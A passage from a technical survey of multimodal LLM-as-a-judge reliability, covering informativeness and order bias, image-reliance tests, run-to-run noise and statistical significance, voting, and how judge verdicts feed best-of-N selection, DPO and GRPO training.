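For GPT-4o, m was 32%, which gives an accuracy of 85.3 − 0.32 × 59.0 = 66.4%, close to the measured 66.45%. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same judge's accuracy would be 85.3 − 0.50 × 59.0 = 55.8%, slightly better than chance.

Zou and colleagues consider the balanced figure closer to a judge's real ability. The right mix of pairs depends on the task, since a judge that grades models prone to inventing details will get more misleading pairs than one that grades careful models.

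A bias of exactly zero is also a demanding standard, because even a fair judge will probably find pairs easier when the more informative answer is also the correct one. But difficulty alone can't explain why all five judges scored well below 50% on the misleading pairs, so they must have preferred the wrong answers.

The judges did make some use of the image. For every model, the image improved accuracy more on misleading pairs than on the others, and removing it raised informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. A judge can therefore have a low image reliance score over a whole benchmark but a higher one on the pairs where it needs the image.

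More informative answers tend to be longer, and length explains some of the informativeness bias but not most of it. Zou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness but no new information. They kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Telling a judge to disregard length therefore won't solve the problem.

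### Changing one input at a time

Preference pairs show which answer a judge prefers, but not whether it would give that answer the same score if the image were different. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests this with 1,804 items from 29 benchmarks. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores the same answer again after a change to the image, the question or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions about images, and people checked that answering them required seeing the image.

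Five of the nine changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The measure for these is bias deviation, or BD. If y is the first score and ŷ the second:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

A fall from 9 to 3 counts as 0.75, because the score fell 6 of a possible 8 points. A fall to 1 counts as 1, and a rise counts as 0. Items that started at 1 are left out because their score can't fall.

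The other four changes shouldn't affect the quality of the answer, so the score should stay the same. The measure here is bias conformity, or BC:

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The denominator is the largest possible change from the first score, so a move from 8 to 6 gives 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. For both measures, 1 is the best result.

The table shows the average over 26 models, four of which Lee and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. It also shows three of the strongest models of late 2025, all with reasoning on.

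| Change | Score should | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | fall | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| No question | fall | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Black image and no question | fall | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated question | fall | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated image | fall | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Description of the image added to the question | stay | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
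| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | stay | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered | stay | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Words from the question printed on the image | stay | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Nearly every judge detected answers that belonged to a different question, but a judge can do this from the text alone. The judges did much worse when the image was wrong or missing. GPT-5.1 deducted only about a fifth of the possible points when it had neither the image nor the question. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better.

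In one example, Lee and colleagues took a question that required a sum based on figures in a financial report, and replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated but treated this as unimportant, and graded the answer on whether its calculations were consistent with each other.

Judges usually did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict, although Qwen3-VL-8B did better without reasoning. Larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. The 72B version of LLaVA-Critic, a model trained for judging, averaged 0.628 over the nine changes, while the 7B version averaged 0.647.

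These averages are easy to misread. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would average 0.44, because it would score 0 on the first five changes and 1 on the other four. The models averaged 0.68 overall, and the lowest average was 0.54. The image alterations also include mirroring, which swaps left and right, so a careful judge should sometimes change its score for an answer about position.

Another objection is that no score makes sense when the image is missing, so a good judge would decline to give one. Lee and colleagues let three judges decline. GPT-5 mini did so on 17% of items, Qwen3-VL-8B on 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 7%. On the remaining items, the judges were even less sensitive to missing inputs than when they had to score every item, probably because they had declined many of the items where they noticed something was missing. Allowing a judge to decline is still sensible, but it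 won't catch most of these failures.

Instructions can help a little. Telling the judge to inspect the question, image and answer in turn before combining its findings raised the overall average from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The average for LLaVA-Critic-7B hardly changed.

### Editing the image so that the answer becomes true

A more precise test changes only the image detail that determines whether the explanation is correct. Suppose an explanation says that a bar in a chart reaches 60 when it actually reaches 40. Khanbayov and Kurban would edit the chart so that the bar reaches 60, leave the explanation as it is, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. Their verdict grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image.

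A judge that uses the image can still score low on this test, because it may read the original image correctly but miss the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a second measurement on the unedited image. The judge scores a correct explanation and a copy with one visual error, and the detection rate is how often it scores the correct one higher. Without the image, it should do so at most about half the time.

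Llama 3.2 11B detected the error in all 22 items from a set of science questions, but none of its verdicts changed in line with the edits. The editing test alone would have suggested that the model couldn't see the images. Six of the 36 combinations of nine judges and four datasets had a grounding score below 0.20 but a detection rate above 50%. Two of the six come from datasets with only 16 or 22 items, so some of these false alarms are uncertain. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average on both measures, with a grounding score of 0.70 and a detection rate of 87%.

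The detection test is the better choice for most developers because it requires no image editing and uses the kind of images the judge will receive in practice.

### Misreading the image or following the answer

When a judge accepts a false claim about an image, it may have misread the image, or it may have read it correctly and accepted the claim anyway. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separate these two errors. They took correct answers, changed a visual detail such as a colour or a count, and had the judge compare the original with the altered version. They also asked the judge the underlying question about the image directly. They counted a wrong comparison as a misreading if the judge also got the direct question wrong, and as following the answer's text if it got the direct question right.

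| Judge | Misread the image | Followed the text | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Perception-Judge is the paper's own trained judge. In the two older judges, more than half of the errors came from following the text, so better image perception alone would have fixed fewer than half of them. The true share of errors from following the text may be somewhat lower, because a judge that misreads an image can still guess the right answer to the direct question. Both older judges are small models, and the proportions could differ for the largest ones.

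The judges' accuracy was above 80% when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, which they could detect without the image. It fell by more than 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. JUPE, the benchmark of plausible explanations, found a similar weakness.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues designed a procedure called BIRCH for judges that can detect an error but don't act on it. The judge first corrects whatever conflicts with the image in both candidate answers and removes unsupported claims. If an answer calls a plane a Boeing 747, for instance, the judge might change this to "a commercial airliner" and add that the image doesn't show the exact model. It then merges the corrected answers into one text and compares the original candidates with that text.

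A simpler method is to have the judge write its own answer and use it as the reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading pairs from 26.3% to 31.8% but lowered it on the other pairs from 85.3% to 80.7%. Overall accuracy fell slightly. The judge rejected true details just because its own answer didn't mention them. In one case, it marked down an answer for correctly describing where a sign was. BIRCH avoids this because the merged text covers every detail in the candidates.

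With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. Gains for the eight judges ranged from about 2.6 to 9.8 points and were generally larger for models with better vision. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points, but the model still got only 45.3% of the misleading pairs right, less than by guessing.

BIRCH requires no training, but the judge must write an extra text for every pair. This roughly doubled the time per item for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. The procedure can also fail at either stage. In one example, the judge copied "5.2 million" into the merged text when the correct figure was 5,200 million. In another, the merged text was correct, but the judge still preferred the more informative answer.

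### Training on answers with altered details

Park and colleagues trained Perception-Judge on about 3,000 sets of three answers. The first answer in each set is correct, the second has a wrong visual detail but sound reasoning, and the third has both a wrong detail and faulty reasoning. During training, the judge scores the three answers, and its reward depends on the resulting order:

r = 1 − k/3

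where k is the number of pairs in the wrong order. The correct order earns 1 and the reverse order 0. Output in the wrong format also earns 0. To get the full reward, the judge has to notice a false detail even when the reasoning around it is sound.

The training reduced Flex-Judge's errors on altered answers from 23.5% to 14.3% and nearly halved its errors from following the text. The improvement on ordinary preference pairs was smaller. With ties excluded, accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for a 4B judge based on Qwen3-VL.

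Training on preferences of any kind may account for much of the improvement on ordinary pairs. In a comparison with 10,000 training examples per version, standard preference pairs raised accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. Pairs with altered details raised it to 64.4%, and the reward for ordering three answers raised it to 64.8%. Park and colleagues don't report this comparison for the altered answers, where the special data should matter most.

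The method needs a judge with open weights and, in these experiments, eight high-end GPUs. Park and colleagues also used a proprietary model, such as GPT-5, to write the altered answers. Since the test answers contain the same kind of alteration, the drop in errors may be smaller for mistakes that models make on their own.

### Describing the image before judging

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) builds on earlier findings that models pay less attention to an image as they write more text. Its judge therefore describes the images first. It then lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its description, assesses both answers on a set of criteria, and gives each a score. The paper calls this a grounded verification chain.

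The chain can be used as a prompt without further training the model. On 500 items per task from Multimodal RewardBench 2, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. The gain on reasoning amounts to eight or nine items and could easily be chance. The chain also makes the output longer for every verdict, and an error in the first description can carry over into all the later steps.

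Kumar and colleagues then trained the judge on 70,000 examples to follow the chain. They rewarded it for the correct verdict, the correct format and consistency. To measure consistency, they swapped the two answers, along with everything the judge had written about them, and had it redo only the assessment and scores. The judge earned the consistency reward if it still preferred the same answer. Before they added this reward, it had chosen the first answer about twice as often as the second.

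The trained judge, MJ1, averaged 77.0% on the benchmark's four tasks, compared with 58.5% for its base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On reasoning it scored 76.4%, below Gemini 3 Pro's 79.5%. It uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so it needs little compute for a judge that scores this well.

It is less clear that MJ1 succeeds by using the image more. The consistency reward mainly discourages a preference for one position, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could in principle earn it with consistent descriptions that don't depend on the image. When they tested the chain on the base model, before training, accuracy fell close to chance if the image was swapped or blank. They report no such comparison for MJ1 itself.

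## Measuring how much verdicts vary when nothing has changed

Tests with swapped or edited images count how often a judge changes its verdict. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same image, question and answers. A researcher who doesn't know how often this happens may mistake noise for an effect of the image, or for a difference between two models.

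Part of the noise arises because a judge writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing it at random from the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the judge uses the probabilities as they are, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Even then, the provider's servers can add small variations. When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order can also reverse the verdict. Because any test has a limited number of items, even a perfectly consistent judge would have a somewhat different accuracy on another set.

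### Running the same comparison again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of text answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The flip rate of a pair is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − runs with the most common verdict / all runs

The average flip rate was 13.6%. Most pairs had lower rates, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. The chance that two runs disagree is also higher than the flip rate. If a judge prefers one answer in 86% of runs and the other in 14%, two runs will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

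These comparisons were hard because both answers in a pair were usually good. A benchmark with clearer differences should have fewer flips. Yagubyan also shuffled the answers between runs, so the 13.6% includes the effect of order. Both judges are small models from one company, and the comparisons included no images.

Test-retest agreement, or how closely a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same items again, can also depend on what it is grading. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that write research reports using text and images, had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 54 fixed reports five times at a temperature of 0.2. On one pass/fail check, two runs agreed only 73.3% of the time on average. For another part of the grade, about 97% of the variation came from differences between the reports and almost none from differences between runs.

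Averages over many items vary less than single verdicts because changes in individual verdicts partly cancel out. In *Look Before You Commit* (2026), GPT-4o graded the same answers to LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions about images, three times. The overall scores were 32.1, 32.2 and 31.7.

### What temperature 0 does and doesn't remove

At temperature 0, the flip rate in Yagubyan's test fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's service. But if the order of the answers was still randomized, that may explain some of them. With random order, even a deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%.

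The judge in Tamba's *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives pass/fail verdicts, so order is not an issue. Tamba examined safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute that didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. On borderline items, up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under several settings. Even when the judge could choose only the most probable token, verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items changed between runs. The items were borderline by design, so verdicts on typical items should change much less often.

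A likely cause is that servers process requests in batches, and rounding can differ slightly depending on what else is in the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can decide which one the judge writes, and the rest of the output may change too. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found changed votes at temperature 0, and points out that they occur when the judge has almost no preference between the answers. Flips of this kind are therefore useful for identifying close pairs.

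Some newer judges don't allow temperature 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, and according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rejects requests that set the temperature to 0. Researchers who use these judges have to measure the variation by running them repeatedly.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, even where that setting is available. One of Miller's examples also applies to judges. Suppose a judge's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. With one run at temperature 1, the variance per item is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from random sampling and 1/12 from differences between items. At temperature 0, the judge is always right on items where its chance was above 50% and always wrong on the rest.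 This removes the sampling variance but raises the variance between items to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging over more runs can no longer reduce it.

### The order of the two answers

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four text judges each pair of answers in both orders and required them to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

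A judge's average preference for one position can hide many of these reversals. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. These partly cancel out in an average, but the judges kept their verdict after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measures order bias in multimodal judges as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. This has the same weakness, because a judge could reverse its verdict on many pairs and still be equally accurate in both orders.

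A judge can have high test-retest agreement and still have a strong order bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested text judges at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, but it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. When every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that.

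Multimodal judges also differ widely in order bias. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which used questions about charts, found little in Qwen2-VL-7B and a great deal in a LLaVA-NeXT model of similar size. The bias can be worse when a judge compares several candidates at once. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best image from groups of eight generated images, with each group shown in one message. Shuffling the images changed its choice in 62.5% of the groups.

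Chang and colleagues avoid this by showing two images at a time, in both orders, and adding up the judge's log-odds. The log-odds for X are the logarithm of the probability of choosing X divided by the probability of choosing Y. Suppose the judge's preference for X adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and being first adds 0.8 for either image:

X first: 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3

X second: 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

Sum: 1.0

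The judge chooses the first image both times, but the sum shows that it slightly prefers X. Using the sum works fully only if the advantage of being first is the same in both orders. It also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which many providers don't offer. Without those probabilities, the researcher can count a pair as a tie if the verdicts in the two orders disagree.

### The number of test items

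Miller gives the usual formula for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of items. If a judge has accuracy a on n independent pairs, then:

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

95% interval = a ± 1.96 × standard error

On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 70.5% on 318 reasoning pairs, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.705 × 0.295 / 318), or 5.0 points. Its 49.1% on 183 general pairs has a margin of 7.2 points, so its accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 56%, and the test can't show whether it was better than guessing. The margin is 2.6 points for overall accuracy and 3.1 for the macro average.

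The formula understates the standard error if several items share an image, because a judge that misreads the image may get all of them wrong. POPE, for example, has 3,000 questions but only 500 images. Miller's correction includes the correlation between items in the same group when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error.

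### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64.2% on the same 318 reasoning pairs, 6.3 points below GPT-4o. Because both models judged the same pairs, their scores can be compared more sensitively than if they had judged different ones. With different pairs, the margin of error for the difference would be 7.3 points, too large to say which judge was better.

McNemar's test compares two judges using only the pairs that exactly one of them got right. Of these, the first judge got b right and the second got c right. If the judges were equally accurate, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either judge. The exact test calculates the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed result.

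With GPT-4o as the first judge, b − c is about 20. The published accuracies don't give b and c separately, and the result depends on both. If b is 30 and c is 10, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so it is strong evidence that GPT-4o is better. If b is 70 and c is 50, the chance is about 8%, so the evidence is weak. Others can run this test only if researchers publish the verdict on every item.

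Running many such tests will produce some differences by chance. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran 18 tests and used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. Only two of the 18 comparisons passed.

The same idea works for average scores. The researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error of these differences. In *Look Before You Commit*, two versions of a model differed by 0.27 points on average over three judging runs, with an interval from −2.47 to +2.03. The interval is far wider than the spread between runs, probably because it also reflects the choice of questions.

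### What voting can add

Majority voting helps some judges and hurts others. Li and colleagues ran judges up to nine times per pair on VL-RewardBench, in random order and at a low temperature. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o mini's average hardly changed. Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 with five votes instead of one.

Li and colleagues conclude that voting helps only the more capable judges. A simpler explanation is that voting reinforces whatever verdict a judge usually gives. If a judge has a 40% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of three independent votes is right only 35% of the time. Both judges that lost accuracy with voting had overall accuracy below 50%.

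Votes from one judge are far from independent. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, the judge has the same chance of being right on every item. At ρ = 1, it is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, so further votes add nothing. In between, they assume that the chance q varies across items according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β:

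s = 1/ρ − 1, α = a × s, β = (1 − a) × s

where a is the accuracy of a single vote. For an item with chance q, the majority of three votes is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Averaging this over all items gives:

three-vote accuracy = 3 × α(α + 1) / [s(s + 1)] − 2 × α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)]

With a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429 and α is 0.3, so the result is 3 × 0.6370 − 2 × 0.6033 = 0.704. The table compares this judge with one whose votes are independent.

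| Votes per item | Independent votes | Error correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | about 71% |

Yang and colleagues' results were much like those in the right-hand column. They had text judges vote several times at a temperature of 0.7. On the LLMBar benchmark, the error correlation was 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy went from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain of eight items out of 419. The formula's median error on this benchmark was 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 when votes were assumed to be independent. The formula had an advantage, because its ρ came from the same votes it was predicting. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

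Voting has helped more at higher temperatures. Ruan and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B by 12.4% with up to nine votes at a temperature of 0.9. *MR. Judge* (2025) reports that voting at 0.9 clearly improved results on VL-RewardBench for a judge trained to reason before its verdict. Some of these gains may come only from removing noise that the high temperature added, so the fair comparison is with a single vote at a low temperature.

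*R1-Reward* (2025) also found steady gains from voting, and found that at least one of 15 verdicts was correct on nearly every pair. The second result means little, because a judge that tossed a coin 15 times for each pair would almost always be right at least once.

### How many repeats to run

A pilot of about 100 items, run twice in each order, is a good start. Disagreement between runs in the same order measures the combined effect of random sampling and the provider's service. Any disagreement between the two orders beyond that comes from order. If the judge accepts temperature 0, repeating the pilot at that setting gives a rough idea of how much the service contributes. Norman and colleagues turned off response caching for such tests because the software may otherwise return a stored verdict, making the judge seem perfectly consistent.

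The pilot also gives an estimate of ρ. If d is the share of items on which one run is right and the other wrong, then:

ρ = 1 − d / [2a(1 − a)]

A judge with 70% accuracy and a d of 12.6% has a ρ of 0.7. On 318 pairs, one run has a margin of error of 5.0 points. Averaging over five runs reduces the margin to 4.4 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.2. Doubling the number of pairs, with one run each, gives a margin of 3.6 points. So for a benchmark average, one verdict in each order is usually enough, and any remaining budget is better spent on more items.

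Repeats are more useful in a close comparison of two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that once two models are compared on the same questions, most of the remaining noise usually comes from the randomness of their answers. On a test of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The averaging requires new answers from the models, because judging the same answers again does not reduce that noise.

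A reliable verdict on a single item takes more runs per item than a reliable average over many items. In Yagubyan's test, one run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, a majority vote of three runs did so about 90% of the time, and one of 11 runs 95%. The less stable pairs needed 15 runs to reach 90%. Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs for every item, which seems excessive for an average over hundreds of items. A rule that needs fewer runs is to start with two and add more, up to about 11, only where the first two verdicts disagree, and to call a tie if the verdicts remain nearly even.

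All these figures measure how closely a few votes match the judge's own majority, which can be wrong. Repeating the park-bench comparison would probably produce the invented name again, because the judge's preference for informative answers is not random. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked and categorized passages in AI-generated multimodal stories for five African communities. Its categories agreed between runs 87.5% of the time. But when its passages and categories were compared with human annotations, it scored only 0.08 out of 1 for exact matches in Hausa. The human annotators also agreed poorly with each other, which explains some of the gap.

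Stable verdicts can be a sign that a judge is missing real differences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to the material that judges graded. The most stable judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for keeping their verdict when an edit did not affect what they were grading, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit did. Evaluators can detect this problem by altering a detail that matters and checking whether the verdict changes, but not by running the judge more times on the same material.

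## Using verdicts to select answers and train models

A judge's verdict can serve as a reward in three ways: to choose the best of several answers for a user, to label preference pairs for later training, or to score a model's answers during training.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench matters in practice by using best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks one of N answers. Two 7B models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with images. Six judges then selected answers by comparing them in pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

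Judges that were more accurate on VL-RewardBench also produced larger gains. The correlation was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL's answers (95% interval about 0.58 to 0.99) and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's (about 0.40 to 0.99). The intervals are wide because there were only six judges, and the second correlation adds little evidence because it comes from the same six. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro, so a judge that is good at those questions has an advantage in both tests. The result is decent evidence that the benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones for exam questions. It can't show that a judge with a 3-point lead will select better answers, or that the result extends to captions.

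Agreement with people over a whole dataset can be a poor guide to selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 text prompts with four answers each, using the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

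The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%. Much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. If scores and quality both follow a normal distribution, the expected recovery equals this within-prompt correlation, so the observed 21% is roughly in line with the expected 27%. Ties, which occurred in 67% of comparisons, probably explain some of the gap. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

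A multimodal judge did worse in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables to HTML. The same model also judged each version, scoring it from 0 to 100 and listing errors, and revised its work until there were eight versions. A program then compared all eight with the correct table.

On 476 financial tables, the highest-scoring version was on average worse than the first version, no matter how Kim broke ties. On 272 tables from other documents, choosing the highest-scoring version achieved 20–28% of the possible improvement over the first version. The judge gave the same score to 49% of the pairs of differing versions for the financial tables and 38% for the others. Comparing versions directly didn't help here, and GPT and Claude judges were not clearly better than random selection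 on smaller samples of the financial tables.

Some of these failures occurred because the judge and the dataset differed on format. For example, the judge flagged section labels in ordinary first-column cells, which is where the dataset puts them. There was also little room for improvement, since perfect selection would have raised the average by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge beat random selection in a trial on 100 tables with a weaker generator, which left more room. Greater room for improvement may also explain why selection worked much better on MMMU-Pro, where answers to the same question can be either right or wrong.

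### Labelling preference pairs

A developer can also store the judge's verdicts as preference pairs and train a model on them. RLAIF-V's claim splitting is one way to produce such pairs. A common training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. This saves compute because the judge doesn't have to run during training. Pan and colleagues point out that the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so they may not cover mistakes that the model starts making later.

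Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three labellers in *Skywork-VL Reward*. They trained a model on each one's labels using mixed preference optimization, a related method that combines several preference signals, and tested it on MathVista. The model scored 69.2% before this training, 71.2% with labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 71.8% with labels from InternVL3-8B, and 73.5% with labels from their own reward model. Labels from a general model with no special training as a judge therefore produced up to 2.6 points of the 4.3-point gain. MathVista has known answers, so a model can't raise its score just by writing in a style that the judge rates highly.

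### Scoring answers during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers as the model writes them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each question and compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

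Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group provides the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a second model to predict the expected reward.

For example, the model might write four captions for the photo of the dog on the red couch, with a plant beside it and a painting on the wall. The judge, which favors detailed captions, scores each from 1 to 10. The table shows the captions' advantages when the judge misses an invented cat and when it detects the error.

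| Caption | Reward, cat missed | Advantage | Reward, cat noticed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog and a cat are on a red couch next to a plant. | 9 | +1.41 | 3 | −1.51 |
| A dog is on a red couch next to a plant. | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.90 |
| A dog is on a couch below a painting. | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.90 |
| There is a dog. | 5 | −1.41 | 5 | −0.30 |

In the first case, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the caption with the invented cat gets an advantage of (9 − 7)/1.41 = +1.41. The error also affects the three correct captions, even though the judge gave them the same scores as before. Two lose their positive advantage, and the model learns to avoid the short one much more strongly.

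Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn noise into a strong signal. If the four rewards were 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last answer would have an advantage of +1.73, more than the caption with the cat. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so a judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 out of 5 will waste much of the training.

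### How judges are trained

The table lists five trained judges and their overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench. For comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model several of them are based on, scored 48.0% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Judge | Output | Training data | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic, score version | a score | GPT-4o's scores and rankings | 52.9% |
| R1-Reward | reasoning, then the better of two answers | about 200,000 preference pairs | 71.9% |
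| Skywork-VL Reward | a number | about 190,000 preference pairs | 73.1% |
| MR. Judge 7B | reasoning, then the best of two to four answers | correct answers and copies with inserted errors | 75.5% |
| BaseReward | a number | 2.8 million preference pairs | 82.2% |

LLaVA-Critic is a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's judgements. Li and colleagues tested two versions on the pairs for which they could extract scores. The version that scores single answers was 14.7 points more accurate than its base model, and the version that compares two answers was 9.2 points more accurate. The better format seems to depend on the task, since scoring single answers worked better for hallucination and comparing two worked better for reasoning.

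Skywork-VL Reward and BaseReward are reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. Skywork-VL Reward learned first from pairs with images and then from a mixture that included text-only pairs, while its image-processing part stayed fixed. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested many design choices. In a trial on a smaller dataset, replacing the usual one-layer head with two layers and a nonlinear function between them raised overall accuracy from 71.2% to 76.5%. Adjusting rewards for answer length didn't help.

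R1-Reward and MR. Judge both learn to reason from examples and are then trained with reinforcement learning. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues retrained R1-Reward, the reinforcement learning stage raised its average score on VL-RewardBench from 64.1% to 71.4%.

*MR. Judge* trains a judge without human preference labels. A model takes an existing answer and inserts a mistake, such as a false detail, an omission or a wrong calculation. The judge must pick the original from up to four options, and receives a reward of 0.9 for the right choice and 0.1 for the right format. During training, its reasoning grew longer and sometimes never ended, so the researchers set the reward to zero for any output above a length limit. Accuracy was 70.3% after training on examples and 75.5% after reinforcement learning. When the judge picked the best of four answers on MM-Vet, a set of open questions about images,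 the scores of the six models that wrote the answers rose by 3.8 to 7.7 points. The results for the 0.5B and 7B versions of LLaVA-OneVision are almost identical, which may be a copying error.

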